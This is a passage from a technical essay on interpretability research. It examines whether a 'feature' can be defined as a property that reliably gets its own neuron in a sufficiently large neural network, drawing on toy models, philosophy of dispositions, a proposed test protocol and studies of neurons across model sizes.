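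The pair calculation suggests why. It puts the threshold at almost 200 times because, if one feature takes a whole dimension, the other two dimensions can hold only four of the remaining five features, and the fifth is dropped. In the squaring model, no feature has to be dropped, since the remaining five can take two-fifths of a dimension each. Scherlis and colleagues did not see the effect with six features in five dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation, because only one dimension has to be shared and two of the less important features can share it. How important a feature must be to get its own dimension therefore depends on the architecture and the loss, as well as on the importance curve.

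All of this assumes that dimensions are scarce. If a network were limited only by how many neurons are active at once, it would benefit less from having features share neurons.

### From a dimension to a neuron

A capacity of 1 guarantees a feature its own dimension but not its own neuron, because neither model has a privileged basis. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, rotating all the feature directions together leaves WᵀW unchanged. The squaring model adds up the squares of its neurons' activations, and rotation doesn't change that sum.

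Applying a ReLU to the hidden layer creates a privileged basis. It also rules out the simplest form of sharing, since a ReLU neuron can't be positive for one feature and negative for another. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with five neurons and ten features, where feature i had importance 0.75ⁱ. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron was dedicated to one of the five most important features. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the top three still had dedicated neurons, and the next three shared the remaining two. One of those three features activated both neurons, and each of the other two activated one neuron and inhibited the other. The number of dedicated neurons fell to two when features were active 15% of the time, one at 12% and none at 8%.

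These results describe the best of 1,000 networks at each setting. Elhage and colleagues say that typical solutions were often similar, but the definition depends on what training reliably produces, and the best of 1,000 runs can't show that. The task is also artificial, because the network only has to copy its input. The hidden ReLU makes copying harder, so training favors solutions that avoid using it where possible.

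They therefore turned to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has separate input and output weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so an exact solution uses two neurons per feature. With three features and six neurons, training finds this solution. The main experiment had 100 features, with importance 0.8ⁱ for feature i, and 40 neurons, enough to compute only 20 features exactly.

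At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron was dedicated to a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few had become slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons represented low-importance features, and there were more of them at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At the intermediate levels, the neurons still dedicated to a single feature mostly represented the most important features, as the dimension-level theory predicts.

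Some of these neurons are dedicated only in a loose sense. A neuron that computes ReLU(x) outputs zero whenever x is negative, which is half of the time that the feature is active. It is perfectly selective but only 50% sensitive, so under a strict threshold it is dedicated to "x is positive" rather than to x. Many neurons also gave one feature a large weight and others small weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker ones were mixed, as with the Arabic latent of Bricken and colleagues.

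The experiment shows that training can give important features their own neurons while other features share neurons. But it varied sparsity at a fixed width, so it does not show a feature gaining its own neuron as the network grows. Note 3's claim that this happens depends on the reasoning about dimensions also applying to neurons.

### Polysemantic by accident

The explanations so far assume that features share neurons because that is the best use of limited space. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. This is the strongest theoretical objection to note 3, because the definition concerns what training produces, not what would be best.

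Their basic model resembles the toy model above, but it has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each training input contains exactly one feature. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until a single neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

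With m neurons, two given features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both stay on the neuron. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is about 64 with 256 neurons and about 4 with 4,096. The counts in networks trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched the formula fairly closely.

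Whether a feature meets the definition depends on whether the number of features stays fixed as the network grows. With n features and m neurons, a given feature shares its neuron with (n − 1)/(2m) others on average. For 256 features, this average falls to 0.05 at 2,550 neurons and keeps falling towards zero. Each feature therefore reliably gets a dedicated neuron eventually, but this takes about ten times as many neurons as features. If larger networks learn more features, accidental sharing need not become rarer. In a network that represents as many features as it has neurons, the average is about one half at every width, and by a rough estimate about 40% of features would share a neuron. Which ones share would depend on the random seed, so with an accepted failure rate of 5%, none of these features would pass even the weak reading, although the network has enough neurons to give each its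 own.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real networks. Because each input contains only one feature, two features can share a neuron with opposite signs and never cause an error. If features sometimes occurred together, the resulting errors would push training to separate them, and with spare neurons available, separating them would have no downside. The push would be weak for sparse features, though, since unrelated ones rarely occur together. The basic model also allows hidden neurons to take negative values. A ReLU neuron's output can't be negative, so it can't hold two features in this way.

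Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can produce accidental polysemanticity too, so the penalty on weights is not the only route.

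## Whether the counterfactual can be tested

We can't work out from theory alone which properties would eventually get dedicated neurons in a language model, because nobody knows the importance curve or the correlations between features for real text. We could train larger networks and look, but it is unclear what the results would show. However many networks fail to produce the neuron, a still larger one might. The experimenter also has to choose which property to look for and decide when a neuron in one network represents the same thing as a direction in another. The larger network may also compute differently, in which case its neurons wouldn't show which features the smaller network has.

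### What a finite number of networks can show

The weak reading claims that a suitable width exists, so one example is enough to establish it. If we take note 3 literally and ignore "reliably", a single network with a curve detector shows that curves are a feature. If we require the neuron in 95% of networks, we need more seeds but still only one width. If all of 59 networks have the neuron, we can be 95% confident that the true rate at that width is at least 95%, because any lower rate would produce 59 successes in a row less than 5% of the time.

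However, no number of failed tests refutes the weak reading. In the pair calculation with importance 1/i, the 500th feature first gets its own dimension at 49,625 dimensions. Someone who tested every width up to 40,000 would never find a dimension dedicated to the 500th feature and might wrongly conclude that it is not a feature.

No finite number of networks can prove or refute the strong reading, which claims that the neuron appears at every width above some unspecified N. A neuron that appears at every width up to 100,000 may still disappear at 200,000. A neuron that appears at none of those widths may still appear at every width above some larger N, so its absence from any one network doesn't refute the claim.

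This problem is less serious than it sounds, because other claims about limits share it and we can still find evidence for or against them. If we define a coin's bias as the share of heads in an endless series of tosses, no finite number of tosses can prove or refute that the coin is fair, but 9,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would convince almost anyone that it isn't. Similarly, we can measure whether the share of seeds with a dedicated neuron rises steadily towards 100% as networks get wider or levels off far below that.

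The comparison with coins is imperfect because all tosses of a coin are alike, whereas a network of width 100,000 may behave differently from one of width 10,000. We therefore need a theory to extrapolate, and the models of the previous section make predictions that we could check. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, accidental sharing roughly halves with each doubling of the width if the number of features is fixed, but stays constant if that number grows in proportion to the width. Measuring sharing at four or five widths would be enough to tell these cases apart.

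Evidence about one feature can also come from other features. On the 1/i curve, features 1, 10 and 100 get their own dimensions when the network has 99, 993 and 9,925 dimensions. We could then predict that feature 500 will need about 49,600, without training a network that large. Such predictions fail if larger networks behave in a way that smaller ones don't. In the invented Norwegian example, extrapolating from a rising trend up to width 1,000 would give the wrong prediction, because the Norwegian neuron has almost disappeared at width 10,000.

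### Naming the property

To apply the formula, a researcher has to supply the property f. The test resembles a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Shi and colleagues contrast probes, which test for a property that the researcher names in advance, with SAEs, which learn their directions from unlabelled data. A researcher who doesn't think of f won't find out that it is a feature. This weakens the definition's main advantage over one that restricts features to properties people understand. An unknown chemical structure in AlphaFold could count as a feature, but nobody could test for it without some way of picking it out.

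We can pick out a property without understanding it, though. The activation of an SAE latent is a function of the input, so "whatever activates latent 1,207" is a property that we can evaluate on any text and look for in a larger network. We can therefore test for properties that have no names, but only if some other method has already found them.

Elhage and colleagues concede in note 3 that the definition helps mainly with features that people have already found. They in effect treat it as a sufficient condition, so a reliable dedicated neuron shows that f is a feature and the lack of one shows nothing. On this reading, nobody claims that the test finds every feature, so its inability to list unknown ones is no longer an objection to it.

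The retreat has two problems. First, it works cleanly only for the weak reading, which is satisfied if the neuron is found reliably at one width. For the strong reading, finding the neuron in a range of models is evidence that the condition holds, but doesn't establish it. Second, the weak reading would also count Norwegian as a feature, alongside Bokmål and Nynorsk.

The other drawback is that a sufficient condition cannot show that a feature is absent. In another note, Elhage and colleagues observe that a list of all features would make it easy to say that a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, though they add that the ultimate aim is to rule out the behaviour, not just the feature. Failing to find a dedicated neuron for deception in larger models would not establish even that the feature is absent.

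### The same feature in two networks

Elhage and colleagues call their definition "slightly circular" but don't say which part is circular. It is most likely the word "dedicated". A dedicated neuron responds to one property, so to identify one we must already know what counts as one property. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, for example, is dedicated if "cat face or car front" counts as one property.

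The formula avoids this circularity in a narrow sense. We can let f be any set of inputs and check only whether the neuron is active on those inputs and few others, without knowing whether f is one property or two.

However, far too many properties now pass. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 1,000 tokens of Arabic script in a test set. If we define a narrower property by leaving out any 100 of these tokens, the neuron is 90% selective for that property and perfectly sensitive to it. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose the 100 tokens. With thresholds of 90%, the neuron is dedicated to each of these properties, and if every seed produces the same neuron, it is reliably dedicated to all of them.

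To single out Arabic script, we need a standard for what makes a property a natural unit, and the neuron doesn't provide one. Bereska and Gavves provide one in their main definition, under which a feature cannot be disentangled into simpler, distinct factors. If we could test for this directly, we would no longer need a larger network to determine what counts as one feature. We would only use it to find out which of these units get their own neurons in training.

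Comparing two networks raises a similar problem. In a toy model, the researcher writes the list of inputs, so a neuron and a direction represent the same feature if both track the same entry. For real data, the factors that generated the data might replace that list, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that the usual notion of a feature in mechanistic interpretability carries no strong commitment to such factors existing. Researchers therefore match features by what activates them or by their effects.

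Matching by activation is straightforward. If a direction in the small network tracks Norwegian, we run both networks on the same text and find the neuron in the larger one whose activation correlates most closely with the direction. Nobody has to name the property or decide whether it is a single one. For rare on-off properties, the correlation is approximately

√(selectivity × sensitivity).

A neuron that is active on all Bokmål text and nothing else is perfectly selective for Norwegian and 70% sensitive to it, so its correlation with Norwegian is about 0.84. For a Nynorsk neuron, the correlation is about 0.55. If we require a correlation of 0.8, we will report that the larger network has a Norwegian neuron, but if we require 0.9, we will report that it has none. The correlation itself gives no reason to choose one threshold over the other. The result also depends on the corpus, since the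 Bokmål neuron would match Norwegian perfectly if the corpus had no Nynorsk.

To match features by causal effect, we suppress the direction in the small network, suppress a neuron in the larger one, and compare how the next-token predictions change. Suppressing a Norwegian direction should make both *ikke* and *ikkje*, the Bokmål and Nynorsk words for "not", less likely. Suppressing a Bokmål neuron should mainly affect *ikke*, so in this case comparing effects distinguishes two properties that a lenient correlation threshold would merge.

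However, the results hold only under the conditions of the experiment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if setting a feature to zero destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but another feature might compensate on different inputs. Adding a feature's direction can induce the behaviour while bypassing the computation that normally produces the feature. If the larger network has a backup for its Norwegian neuron, suppressing the neuron may do nothing, so we would miss the match. Two networks can also use the same information for different purposes, which would lead us to count one feature as two.

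With either method, the standard of sameness depends on the researcher's choices. The researcher doesn't have to say in words what a single property is, but does have to choose a threshold and a set of inputs or interventions. This is still an improvement, because other researchers can vary these choices and see whether the result changes.

### A condition that changes what it defines

Even if we could match features perfectly, a larger network might still have a neuron for f because it computes differently from the smaller one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a counterfactual query as one about how the output would have differed under another intervention, with all other external factors fixed. Width is hard to change with all else fixed, because the larger network has weights with no counterpart in the smaller one, and practitioners often adjust the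 learning rate and the scale of the initial weights as networks grow. These adjustments may matter, since Göring and colleagues found that training parameters, such as the scale of a network's output, can strongly influence how much of a dimension each feature has to itself.

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in definitions of the form "x has property p if r would happen under condition q". The problem typically arises when making q true would change whether x has p (Girard and Moretti, *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*). Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, identified it as a recurring mistake, with examples from epistemology and ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good".

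The best-known example is the electro-fink, described by the philosopher C. B. Martin in 1994. We might define a wire as live if current would flow from it to a conductor that touched it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine that makes it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow on contact, so the definition implies that the wire is live even while it is dead. If the machine instead cuts off a live wire on contact, no current would flow, and the definition wrongly implies that the wire is dead.

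Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis concludes that it is fragile too, because he takes a thing's dispositions to depend on what the thing itself is like and on the laws of nature.

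None of these philosophers discusses neural networks in the works above, so the parallel is ours. Let p be "this small network represents f", q be "the network is sufficiently large", and r be "it has a neuron dedicated to f". Growth can make p false. A small network may represent Norwegian as a single property while larger ones represent only Bokmål and Nynorsk. On the strong reading, the definition then implies that the small network does not represent Norwegian, which resembles the case of the live wire that goes dead on contact. Growth can also make p true. Larger networks may recognize Nynorsk when the small one has never learned to. The definition then implies that the small network represents Nynorsk, just as the counterfactual definition of a live wire implied that the dead wire was live.

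Lewis's assumption about duplicates suggests a more general objection. What a network represents plausibly depends on its own weights and the inputs it receives. But whether f satisfies the definition also depends on the training setup. Two setups could in principle produce small networks with identical weights, but larger networks that give neurons to different properties of the data. Under the definition, the two identical small networks would then have different features.

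None of this affects claims about the training task, since enlarging a network does not change the probabilities Pₙ(f). But using the definition to explain a particular network's polysemantic neurons requires an argument connecting the task to that network.

According to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, most philosophers now consider the simple conditional analysis false. Lewis keeps the conditional but adds a requirement to its "if" clause. A fragile glass has some property B, perhaps in the structure of its material, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking. We should therefore ask what would happen if the glass were struck and kept B. The sorcerer's glass would break, so it counts as fragile.

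For networks, the corresponding condition is that the larger network keeps what the smaller one has learned. The imaginary network of the simulation hypothesis meets this condition, but we could build it only if we already had a list of the smaller network's features, which brings back the circularity. A rough substitute is to train the larger network to imitate the smaller one's outputs instead of predicting the text. Learning more than the smaller network has learned would then do little to reduce the larger one's training loss, although the larger network might still compute the same outputs in a different way.

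Repairing the definition would not make the condition precise. "Sufficiently large" could refer to depth or width, and a property might get a neuron when a network grows in depth but not when it grows in width. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with specifying the conditions for fragility. Striking seems to be one, but it is hard to say whether twisting and shaking are too.

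### A test protocol

These problems rule out a conclusive test, but a test could still be informative. We propose training one-layer transformers like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, with seven MLP widths that double from 512 to 32,768. The depth, residual stream width, data and number of training tokens stay the same, and the researcher fixes a rule for the learning rate beforehand. With 14 seeds at each width, this requires 98 networks.

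Before looking at any larger network, the researcher trains an SAE on one of the smallest networks, which have 512 neurons, and selects 100 latents as candidates. This prevents anyone from choosing properties because they already have neurons in the larger networks. The researcher also needs controls that ought to fail, such as random directions and sums of two unrelated latents, because, as Shi and colleagues describe, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

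A neuron matches a candidate if their activations correlate at 0.9 or higher on text that neither the networks nor the SAE saw in training. This threshold excludes a Bokmål neuron as a match for Norwegian. The researcher has to check the controls again at every width, because a wider network has more neurons that could closely match a control by chance. If more than 5% of the controls find a match at some width, the threshold is too low.

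To keep the number of seeds manageable, we accept a failure rate of 20%. We count a candidate as present at a given width if all 14 networks have a matching neuron, and absent if at most 8 do. If the true rate were exactly 80%, each of these results would have a probability of about 4.4%. If 9 to 13 networks have a match, the test is inconclusive at that width.

| Result over the series | Weak reading | Strong reading |
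|---|---|---|
| Present at the three largest widths | Pass | Pass |
| Present at a smaller width, absent at the three largest | Pass | Fail |
| Absent at every width, though less important and rarer candidates are present at the largest widths | Fail | Fail |
| Absent at every width, and so are less important and rarer candidates | Undecided | Undecided |
| Present at a smaller width, unclear at the largest | Pass | Undecided |
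| Anything else | Undecided | Undecided |

Only the passes in the weak column are close to conclusive. The other passes and all the fails are judgments about a trend, which a wider network could overturn. The less important and rarer candidates help to show whether a property lacks its own neuron because training does not give it one or because the network is too small. The researcher can estimate importance by removing each latent from the smallest network and measuring how much the loss rises on the tokens where that latent was active.

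A pass that rests on one width needs confirmation with 14 new seeds, because if the true rate were 80% at all seven widths, the chance of getting 14 out of 14 at one or more of them would be about 27%. Even a neuron that appears in 95% of networks would appear in all 14 only about half the time. Many candidates would probably remain undecided without more seeds.

Flawed candidates could also produce false failures. Only 81% of the tokens that activated Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent were in Arabic script. Even if the latent had been active on every Arabic token, its correlation with Arabic script would have been only about 0.9, treating the latent as either on or off. A perfect Arabic neuron in a larger network might therefore narrowly miss the threshold. Researchers could correct candidates by hand where their meaning is clear, as long as they do so before looking at the larger networks.

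A second series, in which the larger networks are trained to imitate one of the 512-neuron networks, would address the problem of what stays fixed, but it would nearly double the compute needed. If a candidate gets a neuron in the imitating networks but not in those trained on the text, then probably the small network represents the property and larger networks trained on the text divide it up or replace it.

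## What happens to neurons in larger networks

None of the experiments closest to this protocol follows a fixed list of properties through a series of widths with many seeds at each. Some compare networks of several sizes but use only one network of each size, so they can't estimate Pₙ(f), the share of networks that have a neuron for property f. Others compare several seeds at only one or two sizes.

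### Curve detectors

Elhage and colleagues use curve detectors as their positive example. Each of these neurons responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. Researchers identified them in InceptionV1 by examining the images that activated each neuron most strongly, showing it synthetic curves at many orientations, and tracing the shape of the curve in the weights leading to it. They found similar neurons in other classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network.

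This is good evidence for the weak reading but weaker evidence for the strong one, because it comes from a handful of classifiers with different architectures, not from one architecture at increasing widths, and Elhage and colleagues give no count of models or seeds. Strictly speaking, the neurons are also not dedicated to curves in general. If eight of them covered all orientations evenly, each would respond to about one curve in eight, far below a sensitivity threshold of 90%. Each would be dedicated to a narrower property, such as "curve facing left".

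Curves are also an easy case because they are common in images, and the toy models predict dedicated neurons for features that are important and often active. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is because later layers detect things like floppy ears, which are rarer than the edges detected by earlier layers. Many properties of text are even rarer than floppy ears are in images.

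### Sparse probes in seven language models

For language models, the most detailed early study is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). They searched seven models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text in the same order, for neurons that track any of over 100 properties. The smallest model has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons (6 layers of 2,048), and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons (32 layers of 16,384).

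Their tool was the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons from a layer. With k = 1, it shows how well a single neuron predicts the property. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and recall correspond to what we have called selectivity and sensitivity. A neuron with 90% on both has an F1 of 0.9, but so does one with 100% precision and 82% recall.

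Averaged over models and properties, with the best layer chosen for each, one well-chosen neuron scored about 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. Eight well-chosen neurons scored about 0.9.

To study scale, Gurnee and colleagues reduced k step by step from 256 to 1 in every model. On average, larger models represented properties in fewer neurons, but the pattern differed between groups of properties.

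| Properties | Change with model size | Bearing on the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons needed in larger models | Fits both readings, if the trend continues |
| Parts of speech, compound words | Little change | No sign of new dedicated neurons |
| Some simple properties of the text's characters | Fewest neurons needed in the smallest models | May pass the weak reading and fail the strong one |

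Individual properties were less regular. Some gained a neuron only in the larger models, while others had one at some sizes but not others, with no clear pattern. With only one network per size, we can't tell whether these irregularities come from size or from the random seed.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the trends by two processes. First, networks may learn features in order of how much each reduces the loss, so larger networks also learn features that reduce it less. This is close to the reasoning behind note 3. Second, a neuron may split into more specific ones as networks get larger. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons in the larger model.

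If that is what happens, capital letters are a real case of what Norwegian was in the invented example, a feature on the weak reading but not on the strong one. But Gurnee and colleagues offer the split only as a possible explanation and do not identify the neurons involved. A property that needs several neurons could also be in superposition. One way to tell them apart is to check which neurons are active together. After a split, usually only one of the neurons is active at a time, whereas superposition involves several at once. For future work, Gurnee and colleagues suggest a more direct test, predicting a general neuron's activation from the sum of the activations of a few more specific ones.

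The clearest dedicated neurons were for the context of a passage, such as its language. The 70-million-parameter model has a neuron for French, and setting it to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model might have several neurons for French, or it might have divided French into narrower properties. These possibilities have different consequences for the strong reading, and the size of the effect doesn't show which happened.

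### High scores without dedicated neurons

A good probe score can be misleading. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, including "social security", against other word pairs that shared one of the two words. They found many neurons that separated each compound from these alternatives almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

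Part of the reason is that selectivity depends on how common the property is, as with Arabic script. A neuron might fire on 95% of the occurrences of a phrase and on 1% of everything else. If the phrase makes up 20% of the examples, as it did in these tests, the neuron's selectivity is 96%. In ordinary text, where the phrase might make up one token in 100,000, its selectivity is about 0.1%.

The model can recognize a phrase without a neuron dedicated to it. In one layer, three neurons each responded to "social security" and to different other things, and the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else observed. Two-word phrases never occur together, because only one can end at a given token, and the theory gives little reason to expect dedicated neurons for such features. Consistent with this, probes for compound words needed about as many neurons in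 the largest model as in much smaller ones.

The larger models showed no clear trend toward separating what we now see only in polysemantic neurons. This is a problem for the hope that a larger network would do so, although the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest, which may not be enough.

Other cases were less clear. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, so "heading" would be a better description. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a neuron that detects false statements but did not find one. Their probes improved as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even these probes detected unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

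The study supports the weak reading for some contextual properties, if we ignore the word "reliably". It gives the strong reading much less support, because nobody followed the same neuron from one network size to the next.

### Which neurons recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested reliability more directly. They studied five copies of GPT2-small and five of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text. They subtracted the correlation they obtained after randomly rotating the other network's layers. The difference shows how much of the match depends on the neurons' own axes and not just on the layer as a whole.

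They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other four networks, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in one GPT2-medium network met this threshold. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.16% in GPT2-small. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

The neurons that passed usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. For the universal neurons, the best and worst matches across the other networks differed by only about 0.1 on average, so a neuron that recurred in one of those networks generally recurred in all of them. But not all of these neurons are easy to describe as detectors. One lowers the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050, a description that is more about the neuron's effect on the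 output than about the input property it represents.

The definition allows most neurons to stay polysemantic, so a low share of universal neurons does not refute it. The number of universal neurons is more informative than the share. In GPT2-small, 4.16% of the 36,864 neurons are universal, or about 1,530, which is more than in the larger GPT2-medium. If features kept their neurons as networks grew, we would expect the larger model to have at least as many.

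However, this comparison covers only two sizes and depends on an arbitrary threshold. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small, but only about 460 of them pass the threshold, so the model family can matter more than a nearly threefold difference in neuron count.

A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and removing them significantly increased the loss. More than 80% of them remained universal at later stages. The rest did not, even though the network's size stayed the same, so an experiment on scale has to compare networks at similar stages of training.

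### More recurring neurons, but a smaller share

By 2026, Dravid and colleagues had extended the comparison to much larger models. They looked for Rosetta Neurons in pairs of models from the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, using roughly 10 million tokens of text. The models had about 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

The number of recurring neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. If the total grows 50-fold, from 40,000 to 2 million, the number of recurring neurons grows only about 7- to 15-fold, so their share of the total falls to 14–31% of what it was. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters followed a similar pattern. Untrained networks produced few matches and no systematic trend, so the growth does not come just from having more neurons to compare.

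In Dravid and colleagues' mathematical model, this range corresponds to an importance curve with β between about 1.4 and 2. The model predicts that recurring neurons become cleaner with scale while the others stay mixed. The researchers tested this in language models by measuring how strongly each neuron's output concentrates on a few tokens. Concentration increased with model size for the recurring neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. For the vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. The share of neurons that passed rose with scale among the recurring neurons and fell among the others.

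One recurring neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 of 0.98. Another neuron that responds to JavaScript but has no close match in the other model scored only 0.09, close to the 0.06 from random selection. The collection contained only code, so the test does not show how the first neuron responds to ordinary prose. It is still one of the best examples of a dedicated neuron in a language model of this size.

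These results support the general picture behind note 3, in which the number of dedicated neurons grows without limit but most neurons remain polysemantic. They do not show which reading is correct, because Dravid and colleagues counted neurons at each network size without tracking individual properties. If one French neuron were replaced by three more specific neurons, the count would still rise.

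The text that activates the neurons provides similar but inconclusive evidence. In larger Pythia models, the strongest activations of recurring neurons came increasingly from code and mathematics, and less from general prose and conversation. All the models trained on the same mixture of data, so more exposure to code doesn't explain the shift. Larger models might add specialized neurons while keeping the general ones, or they might replace general neurons with specialized ones. The strong reading fails for the general properties only if larger models replace the general neurons.

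### Why the average neuron may not improve

A larger network can have more clean neurons without its typical neuron being easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger models have more interpretable neurons, partly because larger models might need less superposition. They compared nine vision models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 1 million images and others on 400 million.

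Zimmermann and colleagues randomly selected 84 units per model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With real images as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across more than 130,000 responses, larger models and datasets brought no practical improvement in accuracy. People did worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer models than on GoogLeNet.

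This counts against the claim that neurons in general become cleaner with scale, but the definition doesn't claim that much. If dedicated neurons make up a smaller share of larger models, as the recurring neurons found by Dravid and colleagues do, a random sample will contain fewer of them.

The task also measures how predictable a neuron's responses are, and a neuron can be predictable without responding to only one property. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, participants could see both among its example images and correctly choose a cat or a car over an unrelated image. The models also differed in architecture and training as well as size, and the largest was small compared with the vision models that Dravid and colleagues later studied.

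### What wide networks share with narrow ones

In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) varied the width of networks while keeping the architecture and depth fixed. They trained two image classifiers and a small transformer, along with narrower versions of each. By "features" they mean the activations in the last hidden layer, whether or not any single neuron is dedicated to a particular property of the input.

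One study measured how well a linear combination of activations from several narrow networks could reproduce the activation of each neuron in a wide network. The narrow networks together had as many parameters as the wide one, and a second wide network with a different seed served as a baseline. Networks half as wide did almost as well as the baseline, but those an eighth or a sixteenth as wide did clearly worse. Wide networks also failed to reproduce some activations of sufficiently narrow ones.

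The wide network missed part of what the narrow ones contained, which makes it less likely that a wide network simply contains everything in a narrow one, plus more. However, the part it missed did not improve performance, so some of that part may be accidental mixtures rather than useful properties. The part of the wide network that the narrow ones missed was important for the wide network's accuracy.

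However, the method would not detect a simple split. If a narrow network had a neuron for Norwegian and a wide one had neurons for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the sum of those two could reproduce the first. Duzgun and colleagues would then count Norwegian as fully captured, even though it would not be a feature under the strong reading. Their results show that activations change with width, but not which properties gain or lose dedicated neurons.

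### Superposition as language models grow

Most tests of individual neurons don't show how much superposition remains in the model as a whole. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In weak superposition, a network represents only the most frequent features, without interference. In strong superposition, it represents all features, but they overlap. The size of the overlaps depends on the model dimension (the width of the residual stream).

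When a network has many more directions than dimensions, the squared overlap between directions shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Making the network eight times wider therefore divides the squared overlap by eight but does not bring it to zero.

Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models show strong superposition and match this pattern. They argue that strong superposition helps explain why language models improve so predictably with size, because the loss in their toy model also falls in proportion to 1/d when superposition is strong.

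If features overlap less and less but never stop overlapping, larger models become easier to interpret without giving any feature its own dimension. This would count against note 3 if it applied to neurons, but the results describe a broad pattern across many directions in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The same model could have strong superposition in its residual stream and a few thousand neurons in its MLP layers that each represent a single feature. Evidence from Dravid and colleagues suggests this may be the case.

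### Paying only for active neurons

Elhage and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that size is the right condition. Superposition saves neurons, but the main resource a network uses when it runs is computation. In an ordinary network, the number of neurons and the amount of computation are closely tied, because the network computes every neuron on every input. A neuron for German takes as much computation on French text as on German.

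"Toy Models of Superposition" considers a hypothetical network that uses computation only for active neurons. Suppose that features A and B each occur on 1% of inputs, independently. A neuron that responds to both is active on 1.99% of inputs. Two dedicated neurons are active on 1% each, so together they use as much computation as one neuron active on 2% of inputs. The extra 0.01% comes from inputs where both features are present, which is where the shared neuron would cause interference. Splitting the neuron therefore adds almost no computation, whereas in an ordinary network it would double the computation for that neuron.

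By this reasoning, a network need not be large to have dedicated neurons, as long as inactive neurons use no compute. In preliminary work, Elhage and colleagues compared forms of superposition by how much they reduced the loss for a given frequency of activation. Superposition did not seem optimal, although in the limit it became as good as giving each feature its own dimension.

The argument has limits. Inactive neurons take up memory even if they require no computation, and Bricken and colleagues found that the loss function can make neurons polysemantic even when only one can be active at a time. Penalizing only active neurons would discourage mixtures of unrelated properties, but it would not keep general properties from being split. No token is in both Bokmål and Nynorsk, so replacing a Norwegian neuron with two narrower ones would not increase the number of neurons active at once. The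 network would benefit from the split if the narrower neurons improved predictions even slightly.

### More neurons with the same number of weights

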